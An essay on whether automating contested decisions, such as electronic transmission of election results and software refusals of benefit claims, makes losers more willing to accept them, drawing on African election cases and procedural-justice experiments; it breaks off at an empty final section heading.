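# Does automating contested decisions build or erode their legitimacy?

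## What legitimacy means here, and the case for automating

Governments and companies use software for parts of many disputed decisions. An election commission may send polling station counts to a central server over a mobile network, and a benefits office may use a program to sort claims into approvals and refusals. Buyers of these systems usually want faster decisions and less room for officials to manipulate them. Many also expect that whoever loses will accept the decision more readily because a machine was involved.

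Two bodies of research bear on that last expectation. One concerns disputed elections in which machines transmitted or read the results. The other concerns *procedural justice*, the fairness of how someone makes a decision rather than of its result. Here, an *automated decision* is one in which software performs a step that determines or records the outcome, whether or not a human reviews it.

Whether a decision gave people what they wanted, which psychologists call *outcome favourability*, influences almost everything they say about the process afterwards. A candidate who has just won, for example, seldom finds fault with the count. A better measure of legitimacy is therefore *losers' consent*, the willingness of those who did not get their preferred outcome to accept it as binding.

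### Legitimacy, trust, acceptance and compliance

Legitimacy can be normative or perceived. A decision-maker has *normative legitimacy* if it in fact has the right to decide, whatever people believe. It has *perceived legitimacy* if people believe that it has the right to decide and that they should accept its decision. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) recounts that the sociologist Max Weber used the word only for the belief, and thought that obedience based on belief is steadier than obedience based on self-interest or habit. The philosopher Joseph Raz, who worked on the normative side, distinguished an effective authority, which people obey, from a legitimate authority, which has the right to rule.

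Public confidence in an institution may not match how honestly it acts. An election commission may be widely trusted even if it rigs its count, while half a country may disbelieve an honest count.

The political theorist David Beetham argued against Weber that power is legitimate when people can justify it by their own standards, not merely when they believe it is legitimate. This objection has some force where machines are concerned. Someone may believe in an electronic count because it is modern, yet be unable to justify that belief by their own standards if a rival challenged it. Such a belief could collapse quickly in a dispute.

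*Trust* means expecting, before the outcome is known, that the decision-maker will act honestly and competently. *Acceptance* means treating the outcome as settled and binding. *Compliance* means merely doing what the decision requires, perhaps out of fear or because there is no alternative.

Al Gore's concession in December 2000 shows the difference between several of these. The United States Supreme Court had just ended the fight over recounting Florida's votes, and with it Gore's chance of the presidency. "While I strongly disagree with the court's decision, I accept it," Gore said, in a speech that CBS News reported. He thought the ruling was wrong, but he complied with it, accepted it as final and urged Americans to respect the court. If a pollster had asked him whether the judges had decided correctly, he would have said no, but he would have agreed that the matter was closed. Researchers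 studying automated decisions often ask only the first kind of question, and a person's fairness rating does not settle what that person would do next.

### How much of a decision software can take over

Software can simply transmit or publish an election result, which does not require AI. It can also read results from paper using *character recognition*, which turns handwritten or printed figures in an image into data. Current systems do this with machine learning, so AI normally enters the count at this step.

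Software may also *reject* entries that do not add up. According to the ACE Project's *Receiving Results from Several Counting Centres*, part of an online reference work on running elections, most national results centres program their systems to check arithmetic, test for logical inconsistencies and flag results that look extreme compared with past elections. Fixed rules are enough for all these checks, but they can still cause problems. In Zambia in 2016, the electronic system accepted a polling station's form only if it was complete and its figures reconciled. European Union observers, quoted in International IDEA's *If official election results processed by an electronic tabulation system*, judged that this intended safeguard itself created problems with a number of forms.

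Finally, software may *decide*, as when a program refuses a benefit claim. It may apply fixed rules or a model trained on past cases, and only the trained model counts as AI in the usual sense. Elections seldom use software this way, because adding up votes is arithmetic and the law normally leaves the declaration to an official. Most of the election evidence therefore concerns transmission, publication and reading, while most of the psychological evidence concerns machines that decide. Applying findings from one to the other needs justification.

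At each of these steps, a losing party may want to know whether the output is right and what to do if it is wrong. *Verifiability* means that people outside the system can check its output against evidence the system does not control. *Contestability* means that people can, in practice, challenge a decision before a body able to change it, with access to the evidence they need. A system can be verifiable without being contestable. For example, a party may prove that a published figure is false but find no court willing to hear the case in time.

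### From the polling station to the declaration

In most countries polling staff count the ballots where people cast them. *Cybersecurity of Election Results Management Systems* (McDermott, Prochko and Chaudhary, 2022), a paper for the American aid agency USAID, describes how officials then record and combine the counts. The presiding officer, the most senior official in the station, writes the count on a *results form*, a paper sheet that officials and party agents sign. Staff commonly post one copy outside the station and give others to the agents. The officer then seals the form in a tamper-evident envelope and takes it to a counting centre, where officials add up the results from polling stations, a process called *collation* or tabulation. A small country may need one round of adding, while India has five levels.

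Each of these practices was a response to an earlier kind of fraud. Governments once had the police or the army carry ballot boxes to distant centres and counted the votes out of sight, so reformers moved the count to the polling station. Cheats then began tampering with the results forms on their way to the district office, so reformers introduced sealed envelopes and duplicate copies. The latest addition is *electronic results transmission*, which means sending polling station figures, images of the results forms, or both to a central system over a network.

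Many countries now send results both electronically and on paper. The electronic figures arrive first and supply the *provisional result*, a partial or unofficial total that the commission publishes before the official declaration. The paper arrives later and serves as a check. McDermott and colleagues stress that everyone must know in advance which of the two is legally binding, and when one may stand in for the other. Under Nigeria's rules, as the electoral commission INEC (2023) explained them, if parties dispute the paper result at collation, officials use the transmitted one to resolve the dispute. Under the reverse rule, a *manual fallback*, paper or human procedure takes over when the automated step fails.

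Outsiders can also check the collation without the commission's help. In a *parallel vote tabulation*, observers draw a random sample of polling stations, copy down the count at each and estimate the national result, with a margin of error. If the official total falls well outside that margin, something probably went wrong between the stations and the declaration. The method cannot show which of two candidates won if they finish closer together than the margin, and its estimate includes any false ballots put in the box before the count.

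### The argument in four premises

The belief that automation makes outcomes easier to accept can be set out as a short argument.

1. Disputes grow from delay and human discretion.
2. Automation reduces both.
3. People notice the reduction.
4. Losers then accept the outcome more readily.

Premise 4 relies on the "fair process effect", a finding from psychology that people take an unwelcome outcome better when they think the procedure was fair. It adds the assumption that a procedure seems fair to the person who loses when it is fast and involves no human judgement. The argument leaves out *voice*, the chance to put one's case or view to the decision-maker, and any means of checking the result.

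Advocates of digital elections rely on all four steps, though they rarely separate them. According to *Digital dilemmas* (Cheeseman, Lynch and Willis, 2018), a critical study of election technology, supporters expect new technology to make electoral commissions more efficient, leave less scope for manipulation and make it clearer who won. They expect these gains to make the process, and hence the government, more legitimate. *Smart Tech, Old Tricks* (2025), an assessment of African elections by Martin Acheampong for the German Institute for Global and Area Studies (GIGA), describes the more specific hope that posting provisional tallies online almost at once might prevent disputes. The gap between what voters see at their polling station and what they hear from the national centre days later has repeatedly fed post-election crises, and faster tallies might close it.

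Suppose that the election commission publishes an image of every results form within hours, and that the party agents hold signed copies. Anyone who later alters a form at a collation centre has to explain why the two documents disagree. The Open Election Data Initiative's *Election Results* accordingly asks commissions to publish results down to the most detailed level. The ability to compare the two documents protects the losing candidate. Speed helps because it shortens the time in which someone could tamper with the form unseen, but a fast total without the forms would offer no such protection.

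Wolf (2017) gives a more measured defence in *Election technology*, writing as an adviser at International IDEA, an intergovernmental organisation that supports democracy. National systems need few devices, and online publication is easy to set up and makes elections considerably more transparent. Polling-station equipment costs far more in hardware and training, but Wolf thinks it is worth the effort where a country has a well-defined problem, such as a very slow count or manipulation of the manual procedure.

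Electronic collation of election results is already common. Of the 173 countries in International IDEA's *ICTs in Elections Database* (ICTs are information and communication technologies), 110 enter official results into an electronic system at some level, 54 are marked as not applicable, and 9 have no data. Only 25 countries enter results at polling stations with a live connection to the centre. These totals are approximate because the entries date from 2014 to 2025. Africa has moved especially fast on election technology more broadly, which includes fingerprint registration of voters. Cheeseman and colleagues estimated that roughly half of national elections there used some digital equipment in 2018. GIGA found that by 2025 virtually every country in sub-Saharan Africa that holds multiparty elections relied on some.

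### Where the premises come under strain

Pakistan's 2018 general election is a reason for caution about premise 2, that automation reduces delay. A 2017 law required presiding officers to capture and send results electronically from more than 130,000 polling stations, but the election commission had no time to buy devices, run pilots or train staff properly. It asked the officers to install an application on their own or borrowed phones. The system faltered on election night, and at midnight the commission abandoned it and went back to moving paper. No constituency official met the legal deadline for sending provisional results. McDermott and colleagues report that allegations of manipulation followed, but that no evidence of a cyber attack ever emerged and the same system later worked without trouble in many by-elections. The technology was probably sound enough, and the failure came from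 rushing it into use for a closely watched general election.

Paper counts can also run late, but people interpret digital delays differently. The European Union's *Practical Core Team Guidelines for Observing the Use of ICTs in Elections* (2025) warn that interruptions or delays in a digital system could look like a manoeuvre and create a hostile atmosphere. When a commission promises results in minutes, an hour without them draws attention. Wolf adds that where trust is low, allegations of hacking may replace allegations of manual fraud, and that it then matters little whether any hacking took place.

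Cheeseman and colleagues argue that election technology can open new routes to manipulation and distrust even where it improves the running of the poll, partly because people have an exaggerated faith in machines. In Kenya, the polling company Ipsos found in early October 2017 that 58% of people agreed that elections which use digital technology are "always more free and fair". The country had held such an election two months earlier, and the Supreme Court had since annulled it. Only 49% believed that the declared winner had won, and just over half said that they mostly or entirely failed to understand what had happened during the counting. The 49% needs careful interpretation, because the survey mixed the winner's supporters with the loser's and came after the court's ruling. Still, the 58% and 49% together pose a problem for premise 3. People had assumed that the technology reduced discretion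 without having noticed it do so, and their general faith in it did little to make them trust this particular result.

Few people can inspect the system and settle the matter. During the same dispute, the Kenyan opposition gave journalists what it called a log of activity on the commission's servers. None of the reporters, analysts or observers in the room had the skill to tell whether it was genuine. The document turned out not to support the claim of hacking, but this emerged long after the claim had spread. An agent who doubts a paper form can compare it with another copy, but an agent who doubts a server log has to choose which expert to believe.

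Kenya's electronic equipment for the 2013 election cost an estimated $120 million, about $10 for each voter, and contracts of that size attract kickbacks and suspicion before anyone has voted. Cheeseman and colleagues also think that faith in the machines made the opposition careless about deploying its own agents. In 2013 the opposition had no agent in more than 10% of polling stations, and the main domestic observer group fielded just over 7,000 people, where its predecessor had fielded 17,000 in 2007. When the transmission system then collapsed, the opposition alleged rigging and struggled to prove it. Cheeseman and colleagues acknowledge that technology was only partly responsible for the gaps, since the opposition also had to coordinate many coalition members and had difficulty finding agents in the ruling party's strongholds. But the mechanism is plausible, and it works against losers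 in particular, since they need the evidence to challenge a result.

Ghana is a contrasting case. Its fingerprint readers performed badly in 2012, but a comparatively independent commission retrained its staff and changed its rules, and in 2016 neither party complained about the equipment. As Kenya's former anti-corruption chief John Githongo put it, "You cannot digitize integrity." Cheeseman and colleagues conclude that digital tools help most where democracy is already healthy, and so are likely to help least where countries most need them.

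Independent checks may also explain the good result in 2016. The opposition distrusted the new head of the commission, so it trained its own agents and built its own tally, with photographs of the results forms, while civil groups ran a parallel vote tabulation. Some opposition figures believe these checks deterred manipulation, but nobody can test that because the opposition won. But in 2020 the losing party, which had accepted its 2016 loss quietly, went to the Supreme Court over inconsistencies in electronically transmitted results, and the judges unanimously dismissed its case.

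GIGA examined 120 presidential elections held in 35 countries of sub-Saharan Africa between 2006 and 2025. Court cases followed 82 of them, or 68%. GIGA analysed 80 petitions (it does not explain the difference from 82), and 59 of them centred on digital tools. It gives two reasons for this. First, each new system needs new rules, and losing candidates can sue over gaps in those rules, such as what officials should do when a fingerprint reader loses power. Second, digital systems produce many logs, records and screenshots, which make it easier to bring a case even when the material is inconclusive. Over roughly the same two decades, the share of Africans who told the survey project Afrobarometer that they did not trust their electoral commission "at all" more than doubled.

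These figures count against any simple version of premise 4, but they cannot show that digital tools caused the distrust. GIGA gives no litigation rate for paper-only elections to compare with the 68%. Once nearly every election uses some digital tool, most petitions will mention one. Governments also tend to buy the equipment after a bad election, so the distrust may have come first.

A petition may also not be a failure of losers' consent at all. A candidate who sues has rejected the announced result but has agreed to let judges settle it, which many losers have not done. After Kenya's 2007 election, which was counted largely by hand, the dispute was fought in the streets rather than in court, and more than 1,000 people died.

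## Why people accept decisions that go against them

In the 1980s New Jersey tried to relieve its crowded civil courts by sending car-accident claims worth up to $15,000 to arbitration, a short, informal hearing whose result did not bind either side. Officials expected cases to end sooner. MacCoun (2005), who helped evaluate the scheme, reports in the review *Voice, Control, and Belonging* that cases took longer, because many people who would once have settled privately went to the hearing instead. The share settling privately fell from 92% to 45%. Both plaintiffs and defendants rated the chance to tell their side of the story above winning or keeping costs down.

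Psychologists have been collecting evidence since the 1970s that people in a dispute care about how the decision is made, as well as how quick and cheap it is. The officials had assumed, as buyers of automated systems often do, that people mainly want speed and low cost.

### Control over the process and control over the decision

The psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker began this research. Their 1975 book distinguished two kinds of control that people in a dispute may have. *Process control* is influence over the evidence and arguments that the decision-maker hears. *Decision control* is a say in the outcome. When two sides bargain, they keep both. In mediation they give up some control over the process but can still refuse the outcome. In an adversarial trial they present their own cases and leave the decision to a judge. In a purely inquisitorial procedure, an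 official both gathers the evidence and makes the decision.

Thibaut and Walker asked American students to imagine conflicts and compare ways of resolving them, described without words such as "lawyer" or "judge". A strong majority thought the adversarial procedure was fairest. Later researchers found the same preference in European countries with inquisitorial courts, so familiarity probably does not explain it. People in Asian countries, however, tended to divide their support between the adversarial procedure and mediation. Actual litigants also seem willing to let someone else decide. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures*, a survey of 413 litigants in California, Oregon and Utah, found that they preferred to have a third party in control and a lawyer speaking for them.

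Thibaut and Walker gave an *instrumental* explanation, in which people value a fair procedure because they expect it to produce a better or fairer result. Someone who cannot make the decision at least wants to give the right evidence to whoever does.

In 1978 Thibaut and Walker argued that inquisitorial procedures suit disputes about the truth, while adversarial ones suit conflicts of interest. A disputed vote count involves both. There is only one correct total, which might seem to make the count an ideal job for a neutral machine, but the parties have directly opposed interests and each wants to produce its own copies of the results forms. MacCoun doubts that the two kinds of dispute can be separated in practice, and elections seem to support him. A program that decides from stored records, with no hearing, gives the people affected no control over either the process or the decision.

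### Leventhal's six rules

The psychologist Gerald Leventhal proposed in 1980 that people judge a procedure by six rules, only one of which is about having a say. Tyler's *What Is Procedural Justice?* (1988) defines each rule. The table applies them to an imaginary case in which a benefits office's program stops a claimant's housing benefit after comparing their declared income with tax records.

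| Rule | What it requires | The housing benefit case |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Similar treatment across people and over time | The program applies the same income limit to everyone, which a hundred clerks might not do. |
| Bias suppression | No favouritism or other outside bias | No clerk can help a friend, but the program may make more mistakes about people with several short-term jobs. |
| Accuracy | Decisions of objectively high quality | The decision is wrong if the tax record is out of date or belongs to someone with the same name. |
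| Correctability | Opportunities to correct unfair or inaccurate decisions | The claimant needs to reach an official who can restore the payment. |
| Representation | Involvement of the people affected | The claimant should be able to explain the income before the payment stops. |
| Ethicality | Agreement with general standards of fairness and morality | Stopping someone's rent money without warning may be wrong even if the arithmetic is right. |

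Automation most clearly improves consistency, and it can remove some kinds of favouritism. By itself it does not improve correctability or representation, which depend on what the office sets up around the program.

How much this matters depends on which rules people care about. Four early studies of Leventhal's rules found that consistency mattered most. Tyler then interviewed 652 people in Chicago who had recently dealt with the police or the courts, and tested Leventhal's rules together with Thibaut and Walker's two kinds of control. Seven things contributed independently to judgements of fairness: the authorities' effort to be fair, their honesty, their ethical conduct, people's chance to put their case, the quality of the decision, the chance to correct errors, and the absence of bias.

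Tyler's list omits consistency, probably because someone who has been to court once seldom knows how the court treated anyone else. Our claimant likewise cannot see that the program treated thousands of others identically, but will notice if nobody answers the phone. If that is the reason, consistency, the rule that automation follows best, may have little influence on people who receive unfavorable decisions.

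### What people infer from how officials treat them

In their 1988 book, *The Social Psychology of Procedural Justice*, Allan Lind and Tom Tyler offered a different explanation of why procedure matters. People depend on groups and have to let the group's authorities make decisions for them, which exposes them to neglect or exploitation. They therefore look for signs of their standing in the group. Tyler and Lind later named three: whether the procedure is neutral, whether the decision-maker can be trusted, and whether officials treat them with politeness and respect. This reason for valuing procedure is *non-instrumental*, because respectful treatment matters to people even if it cannot improve their result.

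In a study of people involved in injury lawsuits in three American counties, how dignified they found the process explained more of the variation in their satisfaction with the outcome than how long the case took or what it cost them. The evidence is correlational, so people who were satisfied with the outcome may have remembered their treatment more kindly. Still, the finding counts against the idea that speed matters most to people's satisfaction.

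The theory also implies that fair treatment should matter less when the authority belongs to a group that a person does not identify with. Yuen Huo and colleagues found this pattern in 1996 among union members describing conflicts with their supervisors. Members who thought the procedure was fair were generally more willing to accept a supervisor's decision, except for those who identified strongly with an ethnic minority and only weakly with American society. MacCoun notes that such people are fairly rare in the United States. People with similar loyalties may be more common in countries where parties follow ethnic or regional lines. Fair treatment by an election commission there may do little to make opposition voters accept its decisions if they think the other side controls it.

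### Voice that cannot change the outcome

Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley set the two explanations against each other in an experiment published in 1990. Students did a simulated work task, and the experimenter decided how much work each had to do. The researchers assigned the students at random to one of three conditions:

- **No voice.** The students had no chance to comment on the workload.
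- **Voice before the decision.** The experimenter described a demanding workload as tentative, asked for opinions, and then announced a workload closer to what the students wanted.
- **Voice after the decision.** The experimenter announced the workload, explained that it was final, and invited comments anyway. After listening, the experimenter calmly repeated the original decision.

The students who spoke before the decision rated the procedure fairest, but those who spoke afterwards still rated it significantly fairer than those who never spoke did. The researchers concluded that voice makes a decision seem fairer "even when there is no chance of influencing the decision".

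If people valued voice only for its effect on the result, speaking too late to change it should have added nothing. Lind and Tyler's theory predicts a gain even then, because an experimenter who listens shows respect. The extra gain among students who spoke early is harder to interpret, because they also received a lighter workload.

The experiment does not fully rule out the instrumental explanation. Students who spoke after the decision also felt they had more control than the silent students did, although they had none, so some of the gain may have come from an illusion of influence. However, an earlier analysis by Earley and Lind suggested that feelings of control did not account for the effect of voice. Both motives are probably at work.

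An organisation could then raise fairness ratings by adding a comment box to an automated refusal, even if no comment changed a decision. The students dealt with someone in person, though, and people may not feel as respected when they fill in a web form.

### The fair process effect among winners and losers

A fair procedure usually makes much more difference to people's reactions when the outcome is bad. *An Integrative Framework for Explaining Reactions to Decisions* (Brockner and Wiesenfeld, 1996) found this interaction in a review of 45 independent samples of people reacting to decisions such as layoffs, pay freezes, arbitration awards and a workplace smoking ban. The invented scores below illustrate the pattern, with acceptance on a scale from 0 to 10.

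| | Unfair procedure | Fair procedure | Gain from fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winners | 8 | 8.5 | 0.5 |
| Losers | 3 | 6 | 3 |

A fair procedure raises acceptance six times as much among losers as among winners, halving the gap between the two groups from 5 points to 2.5. Losers who had a fair procedure are still less accepting than winners who had an unfair one, so the fair process effect only partly offsets the effect of losing.

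In a laboratory study by Jerald Greenberg, 102 students did clerical work and some received less than they had earned. Greenberg varied how well founded the explanation for the pay was and how considerately the experimenter delivered it, then measured how much money the students stole. They stole the most when they were underpaid and the explanation was poorly founded or delivered inconsiderately.

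Robert Folger proposed that losers pay more attention to procedure because people resent a bad outcome when they can easily imagine a better one and the procedure gives them no reason to think the bad one was justified. Two later experiments fit this idea, since people felt that having no say was most unjust when a better result had been close. If he is right, a candidate who loses by half a point would probably examine the count much more closely than one who loses by thirty. A second explanation is that people put up with one bad result if a fair procedure gives them hope of better ones, so a party may accept defeat more easily if it expects an honest chance next time.

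Brockner and Wiesenfeld did not calculate an average effect size because the studies measured such different reactions. Some studies found no interaction, and a few found the opposite, mostly when researchers asked people how they felt about themselves, as in one study of 69 students who had just received examination marks. A fair procedure can make it harder for people to blame a failure on anything but themselves, which also gives losing politicians a motive to believe that the count was unfair.

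Most of these studies record attitudes, but some also record what people did. Lind and colleagues examined arbitration in federal courts in nine American states, where litigants could accept the award or insist on a trial. Their decisions were more closely related to how fair they thought the hearing was (a standardised coefficient of 0.47) than to the size of the award (0.20). Tyler and Huo surveyed Californians who had dealt with legal authorities. Fair treatment and trust in the authorities' motives predicted acceptance well, with coefficients of 0.32 and 0.46, but predicted compliance weakly, at 0.06 and 0.12. Their explanation is that fear of force can make people comply whatever they think.

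### Losers' consent in elections

Political scientists have studied the same problem through elections. *Losers' Consent*, a 2005 book by Christopher Anderson, André Blais and colleagues, uses surveys to show that people who voted for losing parties generally trust government less, and are less satisfied with how democracy works, than people who voted for the winners. The gap tends to be wider in newer democracies and narrower where the political system gives losing parties a share of power.

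This gap makes national averages misleading. Suppose that 60% of people trust the election commission. If the country is evenly divided, trust could be 60% in each camp, or 90% among the winners and 30% among the losers. A commission that wanted to know whether its new system had made defeat more acceptable would need to compare trust among the losers with trust among the losers of an earlier election.

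### How much can a better procedure achieve?

In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance*, Esaiasson, Persson and colleagues (2016) doubt that fair procedures can do much to make people accept decisions. They object that researchers often measure how fair people *think* a procedure was and then treat the answer as a fact about the procedure. A government can change its procedures, but it cannot directly change what people think of them, and people who dislike an outcome tend to rate the procedure as less fair.

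Their model separates four links. Link A runs from the actual procedure to its perceived fairness, and link B from perceived fairness to acceptance. Link C runs from getting the preferred outcome to perceived fairness, and link D from the preferred outcome directly to acceptance. If procedure has no direct effect on acceptance, its total effect is A × B, while the total effect of the outcome is (C × B) + D. Even if B is strong, a weak A makes the total effect of procedure small. For example, if a new procedure raises perceived fairness by 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, and B is 0.5, acceptance rises by only 0.1.

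Researchers tested the model in 27 experiments in Sweden. In 18 of them, people read about an imaginary decision, such as a ban on religious symbols in local schools. In the other nine, school classes received real money, about $290 on average, and had to give it to Doctors Without Borders or spend it on a party. The researchers varied who made the decision and how.

The outcome had about twice as much effect on acceptance as the procedure, even when the procedures compared were a direct vote and a decision by experts or politicians. Whether experts or politicians decided rarely made any difference. Getting the preferred outcome raised perceived fairness in 25 of the 27 experiments. In a further experiment with 1,001 Swedish adults, whether a referendum or the council decided on a local begging ban had no significant effect on acceptance. None of these experiments involved software, but replacing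 one legitimate decision-maker with another resembles a government replacing a clerk with a program. The experiments therefore suggest that the change alone would persuade few people to accept a decision that went against them.

People who lose may not recognise a good procedure. In separate research, Esaiasson and co-authors found that people reward politicians who listen and explain if they believe the politicians really did so, but that people on the losing side find this hard to believe.

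Improving procedure may still be worthwhile even though outcomes have a larger effect, because a government can control its procedures but cannot give both sides what they want. The total effects also average winners and losers together, and the equations contain no term for the interaction that Brockner and Wiesenfeld describe. If procedure matters mainly to losers, an average will understate its value to them.

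Most of the procedures in these experiments were also acceptable ones. One was closer to a rigged election, because the experimenters favoured the losing option after a class had voted and made the class vote again. This was one of only two experiments in which procedure had a significant positive effect on acceptance beyond its effect on perceived fairness. The evidence comes from a small number of school classes, but it suggests that people may react more strongly to visible interference than to a choice between acceptable methods.

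Esaiasson and colleagues limit their claim to policies that affect many people at once, and they accept that fair procedures may build trust in authorities over the long term. Most earlier research concerned decisions about individuals, such as a court case or a refused permit. A refused benefit claim is also a decision of this kind. An election affects everyone at once, so it is more like the decisions in the Swedish experiments, and expectations of what a better procedure can achieve there should be modest.

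### When fair treatment pacifies people

MacCoun raises the opposite worry, that authorities can use courtesy and a hearing as an easy way to make people accept unjust outcomes. Some scholars call the result "false consciousness", a Marxist term for people's failure to see how the system they live under works against them.

In a case MacCoun cites from a study of injury lawsuits, the lawyers had agreed on a settlement, but the plaintiff wanted her day in court, and her lawyer feared she would refuse the settlement. The judge put on his robe, led her into an empty courtroom and let her tell her story from the witness chair. She then accepted it. Her testimony had no influence on the terms, and the ceremony would have persuaded her just as well if they had been bad. Perhaps the terms were good, though, and telling the story was worth something to her in itself.

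In their 1970s article *Procedure*, Stephen LaTour, Pauline Houlden, Walker and Thibaut argued that a democracy can identify acceptable procedures only after considering how participants perceive them. But if people like a procedure that produces wrong decisions, only its perceived legitimacy rises, so measuring their approval is not enough to measure legitimacy.

Tyler replies that research on procedural justice describes when people defer to authorities, not whether they should. MacCoun thinks researchers can go further without imposing their own idea of a just outcome, by comparing what people believe their testimony achieved with what it did achieve. For an automated system, that would mean counting how many objections changed a decision and asking people who objected how many they think did.

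It is also difficult to say which of a person's judgements about a procedure is mistaken. Tyler, Huo and Lind found that people choosing a procedure in advance looked for the one most likely to give them a good result, but afterwards judged it by how they had been treated. The later judgement could be a way of coming to terms with a loss, or it could be better informed, since by then people have experienced the procedure.

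A fair procedure does not lead everyone to accept a decision. Linda Skitka and David Houston found that when people had independent evidence that a defendant was innocent, they thought a conviction unfair however fair the trial had been. In other experiments, by Kees van den Bos, Lind and colleagues, voice mattered less when participants knew what other people had received, or learned the outcome before they learned about the procedure. People seem to rely on procedure most when they cannot judge the outcome directly. A party that loses an election can check the total if it has its own signed copies of the results forms. Otherwise it has to judge the count largely by how the election commission behaves, even though a dishonest commission can also be prompt and polite.

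## Whether people judge a machine's decision less fair than a human's

Advocates of automation expect the losing side to think a decision fairer when software makes it, because they assume people notice when a machine replaces human discretion (premise 3). Researchers can test this by describing the same decision to two groups, telling one that an official made it and the other that software did. The differences they find in perceived fairness are mostly small, with some favoring the official and others the software.

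### Impartial, or blind to the individual

Many people believe machines are impartial. Chugunova and Luhan (2022), in *Ruled by robots*, connect this belief with Weber's view that bureaucracies had the advantage of following calculable rules "without regard for persons". In Leventhal's terms, a machine appears to offer consistency and freedom from bias.

Many people also believe that machines cannot take the individual into account. In 2020 David Newman and colleagues found that people thought algorithms for promotions and performance reviews were reductionist, meaning roughly that they leave out whatever does not fit into a number. Lind and Tyler argued that people judge their standing in a group by how its authorities treat them. If so, someone whose case a program handles as one record among thousands may feel slighted.

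A program that ignores who the claimant is cannot favour a friend, but it also cannot make an exception for someone in unusual circumstances. Whether people think it fairer than a human seems to depend on the task. In 2018 Min Kyung Lee found that people judged algorithms less fair and less trustworthy than humans at tasks that seem to need human judgement, such as hiring. Nagtegaal found in 2021 that public employees thought human decisions fairer in complex cases that are hard to quantify, and automated decisions fairer in simple ones. In a 2020 field experiment, workers in a warehouse of the Chinese retailer Alibaba thought their lists of items to collect were fairer, and worked almost 20% more efficiently, when a computer terminal rather than a manager gave out the lists.

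A 2025 meta-analysis, *AI aversion or appreciation?*, combined 442 effect sizes to explain such conflicting results. It proposes that people prefer AI to a human only if they think both that the AI is more capable and that the decision does not need tailoring to the person. By that reasoning, people should prefer a machine to count votes if they believe it counts better than officials do, since a vote count needs no tailoring. They should be less willing to have a machine refuse a benefit claim, because they are more likely to think that decision depends on the claimant's circumstances.

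The reputation of the human decision-makers also matters. In an experiment Miller and Keiser published in 2021, Black participants preferred a red-light camera to a police officer when a picture suggested that the local force employed too few Black officers. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that AI seems more acceptable when people think about the failings of human decision-makers, even if the AI system itself is biased. The researchers warn that promoters of a system could exploit this by criticising officials instead of showing that the system is fair. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2026) adds that organisations may spend too little on auditing AI after launch because people assume it is unemotional and bound by rules. People can therefore believe a machine is impartial without any evidence about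 that machine.

### How much machine involvement people accept

In *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023) asked 1,598 Americans from the online work platform MTurk to read about three public decisions, in which police assessed the risk of violent crime in different parts of a city, a school board assessed applicants' chances of graduating, and an immigration officer assessed where a refugee would probably find work.

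The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements, which applied in all three scenarios. In the first, a human decided alone. In the second, software decided alone and nobody could override it. In the other two, an official received the software's assessment. One official always made a separate analysis, while the other did so only sometimes and usually just followed the software. Participants rated fairness from 1 to 7, and also how accurate they thought the assessment would be.

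| Who decides | Fairness, all scenarios | Policing | School places | Refugees | Perceived accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.89 | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.90 |
| Human who always reviews the software's assessment | 5.20 | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Human who sometimes reviews it | 4.84 | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 5.01 |
| Software alone | 4.64 | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.83 |

Software alone scored lowest, a quarter of a point below a human alone. The effect size, *r*, was 0.07, where 0 means no relationship and psychologists conventionally call 0.1 small. The effect size was only 0.16 even for the gap between software alone and software with full human review. Every average was above the midpoint of the scale, so participants did not, on average, rate any arrangement as unfair.

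Participants disliked full automation even though they thought software alone was about as accurate as a human alone, and their dislike persisted after the researchers adjusted for perceived accuracy. An agency that proves its software makes fewer errors than its clerks may therefore not address most people's objection. Perceived accuracy did explain part of the preference for full human review, perhaps because two assessments seem safer than one.

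The exception was policing, where participants rated officers much lower than other officials and no better than software. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suspect that people may have lost trust in the police after abuses such as the murder of George Floyd in 2020. If so, distrust of the police removed the software's disadvantage but did not give it the advantage a government hopes for when it automates because people distrust its staff.

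People rated occasional human review about as fair as a decision by a human alone. Under occasional review, the official can step in but usually does not, so an agency could keep most of its perceived fairness with a human who hardly looks at the cases. People gave the highest fairness rating to having the human repeat all the work, which saves no labour.

Participants judged these procedures without learning how anyone's case turned out. The ratings therefore describe onlookers, and losers may see things differently.

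### A budget decided by software

*Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, by Starke and Lünich, reports an experiment on how the European Union distributes its annual budget, a decision in which political values are more prominent. In April 2019, 572 members of a German volunteer survey panel each read one of three short texts. The texts said that politicians decided the budget alone, as they do now, that software decided it alone, or that software made proposals and politicians passed them. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending.

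Starke and Lünich's measures follow a division that EU scholars often use. *Input legitimacy* concerns whether citizens can take part in and influence the decision, which is close to voice. *Throughput legitimacy* concerns the process, and respondents rated how fair, satisfactory and appropriate it was. *Output legitimacy* concerns results, and the study measured separately whether respondents thought the budget would achieve its stated goals and whether they accepted and agreed with the decision. All ratings ran from 1 to 5.

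| Compared with politicians alone | Software alone | Software proposes, politicians decide |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' chance to take part (input) | −0.49 (*r* = 0.25) | −0.26 (*r* = 0.13) |
| Quality of the process (throughput) | −0.35 (*r* = 0.15) | No significant difference |
| Achieving the goals (output) | −0.22 (*r* = 0.11) | No significant difference |
| Accepting the decision (output) | −0.35 (*r* = 0.15) | No significant difference |

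Software deciding alone scored lower than politicians on every measure, most of all on citizens' chance to take part. Politicians scored only 1.90 out of 5 on that measure, so respondents thought software would make an already distant process more distant. Software that only made proposals lowered scores only on citizens' chance to take part. Similarly, the American participants tolerated software with a human in charge.

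Respondents also thought software was less likely to achieve the budget's goals, although the budget was identical. They had inferred the quality of the result from the kind of decision-maker. Starke and Lünich conclude that a system may produce good decisions without people seeing it as legitimate. The finding applies better to decisions about who should get what than to vote counts, because a budget, unlike a vote count, has no correct answer that a machine could calculate.

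### Choosing the machine, then rating its decisions

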